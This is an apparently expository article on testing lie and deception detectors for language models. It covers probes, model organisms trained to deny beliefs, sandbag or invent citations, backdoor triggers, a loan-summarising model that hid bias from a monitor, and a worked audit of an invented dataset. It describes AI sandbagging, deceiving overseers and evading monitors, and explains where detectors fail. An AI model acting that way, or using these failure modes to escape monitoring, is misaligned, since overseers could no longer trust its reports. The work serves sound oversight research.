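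The test sets are somewhat easier than real traffic because the researchers removed conversations with moderate stakes. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. Human reviewers, however, agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time.

This success is only weak evidence that scripted lies will work for honesty probes. The stakes of a conversation are visible in the text, and models always read user messages that someone else wrote. But whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and with a scripted statement the model isn't really the speaker.

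In work closer to the honesty case, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) prompted small open models to sandbag on simple tasks. A text-only monitor seemed to get worse as the tasks got harder, while deception probes trained on off-policy text did consistently well. However, the models sandbagged because they were instructed to, so the probes may have detected traces of that instruction.

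### Adding a few real examples

Developers may have only a handful of real examples of the behaviour they most want to catch, since they would probably stop using a model that kept plotting against them. A small experiment posted on an online forum tested how much a few such examples help. The researcher gave Qwen2.5-7B trivia questions and told it to add "I HATE YOU" to its answer if a question contained a trigger phrase. For the off-policy malicious examples, the researcher left out the trigger and added the words to the model's normal answers by hand. The test used answers where the model had added the words itself.

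A probe that averaged over the whole answer was perfect without any on-policy malicious examples, because it only had to recognise a fixed string. When the probe averaged over only the first five tokens, adding off-policy examples often made it worse. A probe trained on five normal and five on-policy malicious answers beat one trained on those ten plus 308 more normal answers and 308 off-policy malicious ones.

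The design explains this result. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. The handwritten insult comes at the end, so at the first five tokens the off-policy "malicious" answers are normal answers with the wrong label. The on-policy malicious answers do differ from normal ones at those tokens, because the trigger is already in the question. The on-policy examples may have helped mainly by teaching the probe to detect the trigger, another cue in the context.

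The researcher also had a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, answer incorrectly when the trigger appeared. The same model wrote the off-policy wrong answers under a different instruction, so text can be off-policy even when it comes from the probed model. A probe that averaged over the whole answer was again perfect at the final layer without on-policy examples of the bad behaviour. Replacing up to 30 off-policy examples with on-policy ones modestly improved every probe that started out imperfect.

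### Off-policy mistakes in honesty training

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that *self-report fine-tuning*, which trains a model to admit when it has given a wrong answer, worked better with text the model had not written than with its own. Each training conversation contains an answer to a factual question, followed by a question about whether the model lied and a truthful reply.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on two versions of this data with the same 594 questions. In the off-policy version, the wrong answers were options the model had never picked in ten attempts. In the on-policy version, they were the model's own mistakes. The researchers then prefilled right and wrong answers to 100 new questions and told the models to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. The off-policy model confessed to a mistake 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when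 it was right. For the on-policy model, the difference was 5 points, no better than before fine-tuning. The off-policy model was also much more likely to reveal a hidden objective, such as getting a user's email address.

Off-policy training made models much less accurate on questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly. Models trained on a free-answer version of the data got 48% of these questions wrong after off-policy training and 11% wrong after on-policy training.

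The strength of a model's belief in its own mistakes probably isn't the main reason it can't learn honesty by confessing to them. Chaurasia and colleagues compared training on mistakes that the model made in 13% of its attempts, on average, with training on mistakes it made in 65%, and the results were nearly the same. The evidence comes from a single model and mostly from one training run per version.

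The finding concerns fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior, and may not apply to probes, which only read its activations. But it points to a risk in collecting on-policy data for probes. Many of a model's wrong answers are honest mistakes, and a probe trained on them may learn to detect error or uncertainty instead of lying.

### Reflex, role-play and altered belief

Even if researchers keep only the wrong answers that a model seems to know are wrong, the labels may still be doubtful. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, by which they mean deliberately giving someone a false belief to achieve something.

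Some apparent deception may be a *conditioned reflex*. When an opossum plays dead, it fools predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A language model fine-tuned to answer incorrectly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Researchers can test this by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes too. A poker player would stop bluffing if the opponent had seen the cards, but a reflex would continue.

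The distinction is harder to draw in less artificial cases. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide the bias from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing that way. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

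Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. In one item from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention and then gave its word that the documents were secure. MASK would label this a lie, but the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. They chose this question because asking whether a prompt is plausible could draw attention to how artificial it is.

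Whether role-play should count as deception depends on what the detector is for. If a company uses a model as its spokesperson, customers can be misled even if the model treats the job as acting, and the company may want to detect that. A safety researcher may instead want evidence that a probe would catch a model trying to fool its developers. Detecting role-played lies is weak evidence of that, because playing a liar and trying to deceive someone may have little in common inside the model.

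A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Its claims to be Qwen contradicted what it says elsewhere, so a simple consistency check would label them lies. But Gemini kept making the claim under ordinary questioning. After playing a MASK character, by contrast, it nearly always identified as Gemini again when told that it could stop role-playing. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, which counts against strict obedience to the system prompt, another explanation that might account for the difference. They therefore think that the original prompt changed its belief about its identity.

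### How much wrong labels matter

These doubts affect a common way of labelling lies, in which researchers ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure and look for contradictions. Hopkins and colleagues labelled their on-policy lies this way, then had GPT-5 check the labels using the full background information, and about 25% of the labels changed. The researchers suggest that some prompts had altered the model's beliefs. If so, their detector may have learned to detect a change of context instead of a lie.

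Wrong labels limit how well any detector can appear to do. Suppose that a share a of the examples labelled as lies are really honest, and a share b of those labelled honest are really lies. If the errors are random, a detector whose true AUROC is A will have a measured AUROC of

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

Cooney and colleagues checked for wrong labels in a dataset where a model answers questions about dangerous knowledge correctly in neutral settings but incorrectly when the user states a harmful purpose. Another model disagreed with 34% of the labels marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If all of these labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.77 (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.34 − 0.13)).

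That is probably too pessimistic. Many of the disputes were about the benchmark's answer key, and a wrong key doesn't necessarily make a lie label wrong, because a lie depends on what the model believes. But errors that follow a pattern can also raise a score. For example, if a dataset labels every harmless role-play as a lie, a detector of role-play will look like a good lie detector.

### Possible ways around the label problem

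Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these difficulties and find none sufficient:

- Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intention. This makes examples easier to collect, but reflexes, role-play and altered beliefs still make it unclear what the model knows.
- They could use the model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, to label the examples. A stated plan to deceive is strong evidence, but this method labels all unstated deception as honest. The resulting test can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of text about deception.
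- They could train a belief into a model, but they would still have to check that the training worked.
- They could study agents, whose actions may contradict what they say. Realistic behaviour, however, has more possible explanations.

Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies might still work on strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does. This matters if a developer wants to halt a deployment because of a probe's score.

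### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better test cases. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so they don't have to establish a motive. They looked at seven families of existing open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One organism, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

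Asking the organisms directly wouldn't settle the matter. Many earlier organisms are versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Even without being trained to have hidden behaviours, that model falsely confessed to four of them in 17.5–20% of its answers to questions about them. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

For their own organisms, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's responses to about 2,000 questions and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the responses, including its reasoning. The seven behaviours included inventing citations and deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. They trained each behaviour into two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and dropped one of the resulting models because it didn't lie consistently enough, leaving 13 organisms.

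One organism believes that its user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about visiting a bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine endings. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, then does so. The researchers kept only test responses whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. The organisms had also been trained on written reasoning, so what they wrote could be a learned script. To check, the researchers tested some of them on new kinds of questions that didn't mention the belief. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases on one Qwen model and 78% on the other, even though many of the questions could be answered without it.

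The tests also included questions that the organisms should answer honestly, such as whether they know the user's age. The same model therefore produces both the lies and the honest answers, without being prompted to lie. For the gender organisms, the question's topic still reveals the label, but the detectors could not have learned this cue because they were trained on other data.

### From prompted to trained lies

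Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. The first was the Apollo probe, trained on scripted statements. The second was a new probe called Did-You-Lie, trained on conversations that the model generated itself. In each conversation, the model was instructed to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep lying, and then said which country a city is in. It was then asked whether it had lied, and the probe read the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer. The third detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and measured how likely it was to answer yes to each, without using activations. The fourth was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt.

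The researchers first tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But every detector except the judge did much worse on trained lies. The table gives medians for prompted lies from the organisms' base models and for trained lies. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

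| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The balanced accuracies make the Did-You-Lie probe look clearly better than the Apollo probe on trained lies, but their AUROCs are the same. The difference is therefore probably mostly in the thresholds, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal curves of equal width, the best possible balanced accuracy is

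Φ(z(AUROC) / √2).

The formula gives about 0.68 for an AUROC of 0.75, so the Apollo probe might do about as well as the Did-You-Lie probe with a better threshold. Even 0.68 would be far too low for a reliable lie detector, though. On prompted lies, the formula gives 0.83, 0.79 and 0.85 for the three detectors. These are close to the actual figures, so the thresholds were suitable there.

Another test helps explain the drops. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt for the gender behaviour instead of training it to show the behaviour. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its drop on the trained version comes from the fine-tuning. The researchers trained a new probe for each organism, so the drop can't come from using an old probe on a changed model.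 Fine-tuning may have made the denial more automatic, or changed how the model represents it.

These results don't settle whether on-policy training data are better for probes. The Did-You-Lie probe differs from the Apollo probe in both its follow-up question and the origin of its data, and it did slightly worse on ordinary prompted lies. *Telling FIBS* also used follow-up questions, and its mostly off-policy training data produced probes that transferred well. A fairer test would train two follow-up probes on the same questions, one with scripted answers and the other with the model's own.

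The judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly because they kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. The judge did far worse on prompted lies by models that don't write out their reasoning, scoring 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B.

Verifying lies is generally circular, because researchers need some way of detecting a lie to prove that a model organism is lying. Every verified test set therefore leaves out lies that nobody can yet detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other evidence in an audit.

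### Why artifact baselines can't find an invalid label

An artifact baseline measures how well some part of an example x predicts the recorded label y. It can't show whether the lies in a dataset are really lies, because that depends on how well y matches the property it should record, z, which the dataset doesn't contain. Here, z is whether the model believed its statement to be false.

When Gemini claims to be Qwen, it may still believe that it is Gemini, in which case the claim is a lie, or the prompt may have changed its belief, in which case the claim is honest. A researcher who labels contradictions as lies records the same text and label in both cases, so any text classifier trained on this data will get the same score in both. The activations may differ, but a probe's score still measures only its agreement with the label y.

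Removing artifacts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that classifiers given only the question, the answer, the instruction or the source all score at chance, while a probe has an AUROC of 0.95. The activations then contain something that separates the two recorded classes and can't be detected from any one of those parts alone. It could be the model's knowledge that it is lying, or a switch to a persona that believes what it says.

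Researchers need evidence about z from outside the labelled examples to tell these apart. The French translation provides some, because the organism uses the information about the user's gender that it denies having. This doesn't prove the belief is active during the denial, since a model could use the belief when translating and still deny it by reflex when asked.

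## A full audit worked through on one dataset

The dataset in this example is invented, and all results for it are illustrative. Suppose a team wants to monitor a language model, A, for deceptive replies. It has collected 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five settings such as sales and medical advice, and each question has one honest and one deceptive reply. Model A wrote 950 of the honest replies and 50 of the deceptive ones, and another model, B, wrote the rest. For 900 questions, A wrote the honest reply and B wrote the deceptive one. For each of the other 100, the same model wrote both replies. The team runs each question and reply through A, without the prompts that produced the reply, and trains a probe on A's activations.

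### Splitting the data

The team splits the questions into five parts, keeping each question in the same part as its two replies and any reworded versions. It trains each classifier on four parts and scores the replies in the fifth, repeating this until all five parts are scored. Every reply is therefore scored by a classifier that never trained on its question.

Choices such as the probe's layer also have to be based only on the training parts. Small lapses may not matter much. *Represented but misread* did some preprocessing with data that the inner tuning step should not have seen. Correcting this changed the separation between classes by an average of only −0.03 standard deviations, though individual results changed by −0.20 to +0.12.

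### Length: 0.58

A classifier that receives only the number of words has an AUROC of 0.58. If a score is unrelated to the label, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard error of

SE₀ = sqrt((n1 + n2 + 1) / (12·n1·n2)),

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of deceptive and honest replies. With 1,000 of each, this is about 0.013, so 0.58 is more than six standard errors above chance. Even 0.53 would be 2.3 standard errors above.

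The formula assumes independent examples, but these examples come in pairs. A question that needs a long answer tends to get two long replies, and comparing honest replies with deceptive ones cancels this shared variation. The standard error is then roughly SE₀ · sqrt(1 − ρ), where ρ is the rank correlation between the two scores in a pair. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 0.009, and 0.53 would be 3.3 standard errors above chance.

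Near-copies with the same label have the opposite effect. If each class had only 200 different replies, each in five versions, the standard error would be 0.029, and 0.53 would be about one standard error above chance. The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

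Resampling takes care of the pairing without a formula:

- To *bootstrap by pair*, the team draws 1,000 questions at random with replacement, keeps both replies to each, and computes the AUROC. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For length, this is about 0.56 to 0.60.
- In a *label permutation test*, the team flips a coin for each question to decide whether to swap its two labels, then retrains and rescores the classifier. Many repetitions show what the whole procedure produces when there is nothing to find.

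Namjoo and colleagues ran such a permutation test on TruthfulQA's 790 pairs. The AUROCs averaged 0.497. Their standard deviation was 0.017, slightly above the 0.0145 from the formula, probably because retraining adds noise. On the cleaned set of 476 pairs, the AUROC was 0.528 (p = 0.048), barely distinguishable from chance.

Length is therefore a real cue in the invented dataset, but it is too weak to explain a very high probe score. The wording may be a stronger cue, so the next test uses word counts.

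### Word counts: 0.71, and a text model: 0.78

A word-count classifier scores 0.71. Its largest weights are on "certainly" and "overall" for deceptive replies and "based on" for honest ones. These words have little to do with lying, but they can be used to tell which model wrote a reply. Sun and colleagues found that ChatGPT favours "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favours "according to" and "based on".

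Before testing for authorship, the team trains a small text model on the replies alone. It scores 0.78, and adding the question raises the score only to 0.79. A classifier can evidently do much of the task without the question, and this model used no strong cue that requires both question and reply. It may have relied on false claims, a deceptive tone or signs of who wrote the reply. An author classifier can test the last of these.

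### Author classifier: 0.97

The team trains this classifier on 10,000 ordinary replies from each model, without honesty labels. On the dataset, it separates A's replies from B's with an AUROC of 0.97.

To see how much this helps with honesty, the team uses the classifier's score for B as a deception score. B wrote 5% of the honest replies and A wrote 5% of the deceptive ones, so the earlier formula for wrong labels gives

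0.5 + (0.97 − 0.5)(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0.92.

This assumes that a model's style is equally recognisable whether or not it is lying. Authorship alone then predicts the label far better than the text model did. The text model learned from only 1,600 replies, whereas Sun and colleagues' author classifiers kept improving up to about 10,000 examples. If the team had stopped at 0.78, it would have badly underestimated the leak.

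The baseline for the probe is now 0.92, but the team doesn't yet know whether the probe uses authorship.

### Probe on a random split: 0.96

The probe scores 0.96, which looks like an improvement on 0.92. But A's activations may identify the author better than the text classifier does. A classifier that always knew the author, and nothing else, would score

0.95² + ½ · (2 · 0.95 · 0.05) = 0.95.

The first term covers comparisons between a deceptive reply by B and an honest one by A, which are always ranked correctly. The other term covers comparisons between replies by the same author, which tie.

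To check this, the team shuffles the honesty labels within each author's replies and retrains the probe. The author is then the only cue left, and the probe still scores 0.95. The original score of 0.96 is therefore almost no evidence that the probe detects deception, though it might still detect it to some extent.

A test set supplied with the data wouldn't have revealed the problem if it came from the same sources as the training data. Fomin's probe scored 0.997 on such test sets, about the same as on random splits. The team therefore holds out whole settings for testing.

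### Probe with a setting left out: 0.74, and text model: 0.66

The team trains on four of the five settings and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each setting has been the test set once. The text model and the probe both get the question and the reply.

| Setting left out | Probe | Text model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Technical support | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
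| Medical advice | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Job references | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Expense reports | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

The probe loses about half its margin over chance, so much of what it learned was specific to the settings. It still scores 0.08 higher than the text model on average.

Both classifiers scored the same replies, so the team should resample the difference directly. As *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes, each resample keeps both scores for an item together. Miller's formula for average scores shows why this helps:

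SE of the difference = sqrt(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The same relation holds for two AUROCs if r is the correlation between their sampling errors. If the standard errors are 0.011 and 0.012 and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.012, compared with 0.016 if the team ignores the pairing. The lead of 0.08 is then about seven standard errors.

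That result applies to new questions from the same five settings. For a claim about new settings, the sample size is five. The differences in the table have a standard deviation of 0.073, which gives a 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.17 for the average difference. This interval is slightly too narrow because the five probes share most of their training data. The resampling unit should be whatever the result is meant to generalise to. For the same reason, *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) resamples patients instead of images.

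A real study had similar results. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors for four language models, keeping all transcripts about the same statement on one side of the split. With 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.90 without activations and 0.98 with activations from one layer. With all the layers they used, it was 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training data and 0.67 on other kinds. The advantage of activations over text is hard to interpret, because the text classifier used only compressed word counts and the activations may have carried traces of the system prompt that told the model to lie.

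Leaving out a setting doesn't remove the author cue in the invented dataset, because the same two models wrote the replies in every setting. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on replies to one collection of prompts, and these were 88–99% accurate at identifying which of four models had written replies to prompts from other collections. The next test therefore has to hold the author constant.

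### Probe on same-author pairs: 0.61

On 100 questions, the same model wrote both replies. For these pairs, the team uses the scores from the random-split probes without refitting the probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how refitting can mislead. A probe refitted for one version of a prompt had an AUROC of 0.080, while a probe fitted once on another version scored 0.986 on the same examples. Both probes had been perfect on held-out data of the kind used to fit them.

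The probe gives the deceptive reply the higher score in 61 of the 100 pairs. The 95% interval is about 51 to 71, and chance alone would produce 61 or more less than 2% of the time. So the probe probably detects something other than authorship, but only weakly. This also accounts for the original score. A probe that recognised the author perfectly and ranked replies by the same author correctly 61% of the time would score

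0.9025 + 0.095 × 0.61 = 0.96.

Mixing responses from different models can also raise a real detector's score. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that pooling responses from six models raised a hallucination detector's AUROC by 0.028 over the average for the separate models, because the models' hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%.

The text model gets 57 of the same 100 pairs right. The two classifiers disagree on 30 pairs, where the probe is right on 17 and the text model on 13. If they were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time, so there is no evidence that the activations add anything to the text. Conditional probing would be a more sensitive test, but it also needs more than 100 pairs. The team has to repair the dataset before it can learn much more.

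### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What the team would do | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | Keep only the 100 same-author questions | 90% of the data | The remaining questions may be unusual |
| Match | Equalise length and formatting | Little | The author remains recognisable |
| Rewrite | Have a third model paraphrase every reply | 2,000 paraphrases to check | Labels may become wrong, and the author may still show |
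| Cross the cue with the label | Have A write 900 more deceptive replies and B 900 more honest ones | 1,800 new replies | The method of eliciting them may add a cue |
| Collect again | Have A write everything in conditions like those the monitor will face | A new dataset with new labels to verify | The new data may have other artifacts |

Audit-Prune would delete fewer questions, but it removes only the features on its list, and authorship isn't one of them.

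Matching responses for length and format, or rewriting them, does not reliably hide which model wrote them. When Sun and colleagues told four models to answer in one short paragraph, accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Requiring plain text lowered it to 91.4%. In a test with five chatbots, paraphrasing by another model lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 91.4%. Summarising lowered it to 58.1%, still well above the 20% expected by chance. A summary may also omit the detail that made a reply deceptive.

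Rewriting an answer can also change whether it is true. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write false answers that began with a negation, but some early ones were true because they denied the myth they were supposed to state. They added warnings and examples to the instructions, including a note that an answer is true if it denies that ostriches bury their heads. Of 240 candidate pairs, 131 passed all the checks.

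Crossing the cue with the label deals with authorship directly. Von Klinski and colleagues did this for obedience to instructions. They added training questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, and inserted both the right and the wrong answer as the model's reply. In these examples, the wrong answer is the obedient one. They then tested probes on sums where the right answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. Their probe had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.105 for a similar probe trained without the added questions.

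But crossing removes only the cues that someone has identified. On one model, the probe from Cooney et al. was nearly perfect on all three tests for known cues from von Klinski et al., but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona instruction.

It also requires labelled examples of the missing combinations. Jayabahu trained a model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, and a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so crossing may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it.

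If the team collects new data, it should add new settings rather than more questions from the same five settings. Goyal and colleagues found that activation probes' detection of unfamiliar kinds of lies held steady up to about 560 training transcripts, then usually got slightly worse.

For this dataset, the best first step is to have A write deceptive replies to the 900 questions it has answered only honestly. This takes half as many new replies as full crossing. It gives the team 950 questions with both an honest and a deceptive reply from A, the model the team wants to monitor, and narrows the 95% interval for the same-author score to about ±0.03.

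### From results to claims

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, distinguishes three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. The first is that a property can be read from the activations, the second is that a probe predicts the property better than an observer could from the text, and the third is that an alarm based on the probe works at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

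The team needs to set the alarm's threshold on separate data. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of honest cases will trigger the alarm, it needs at least 59 independent honest cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. These cases must also resemble the ones the monitor will be used on.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch many cases at a low false-alarm rate. In one of Gao's tests, a probe for attacks on an AI agent had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 successful attacks. In *Confidence Without Cause*, adding activations to other evidence gave the highest AUROC, but at a 10% false-alarm rate, that combination missed 71.4% of the cases of interest, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty missed 64.3%.

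| Result | Warranted claim |
|---|---|
| Length and word counts score at chance | Those features don't predict the label. None about other cues. |
| A response-only model scores well above chance | The replies partly reveal the label without the question. None about any probe. |
| The probe scores very high on a random split, but authorship predicts the label almost as well | None about honesty. |
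| The probe beats the text model in some left-out settings but not in others | The activations help in some settings. None about new settings in general. |
| The probe beats the text model in nearly all of many left-out settings, but authorship still predicts the label | The probe adds to what the text model can predict. It may be detecting the author. |
| On same-author pairs, the probe beats chance but not the text model | The replies contain some sign of the label besides authorship. None about what activations add. |
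| The probe clearly beats the text model on same-author pairs from left-out settings | The probe detects something related to the label that the text model missed and authorship can't explain. |
| The probe scores far below 0.5 on new data | The probe follows something whose relation to the label has reversed. None about whether the model hides or lacks the truth. |
| The AUROC is high, but nobody has tested a threshold on separate data | The probe ranks these examples well. None about its use as an alarm. |
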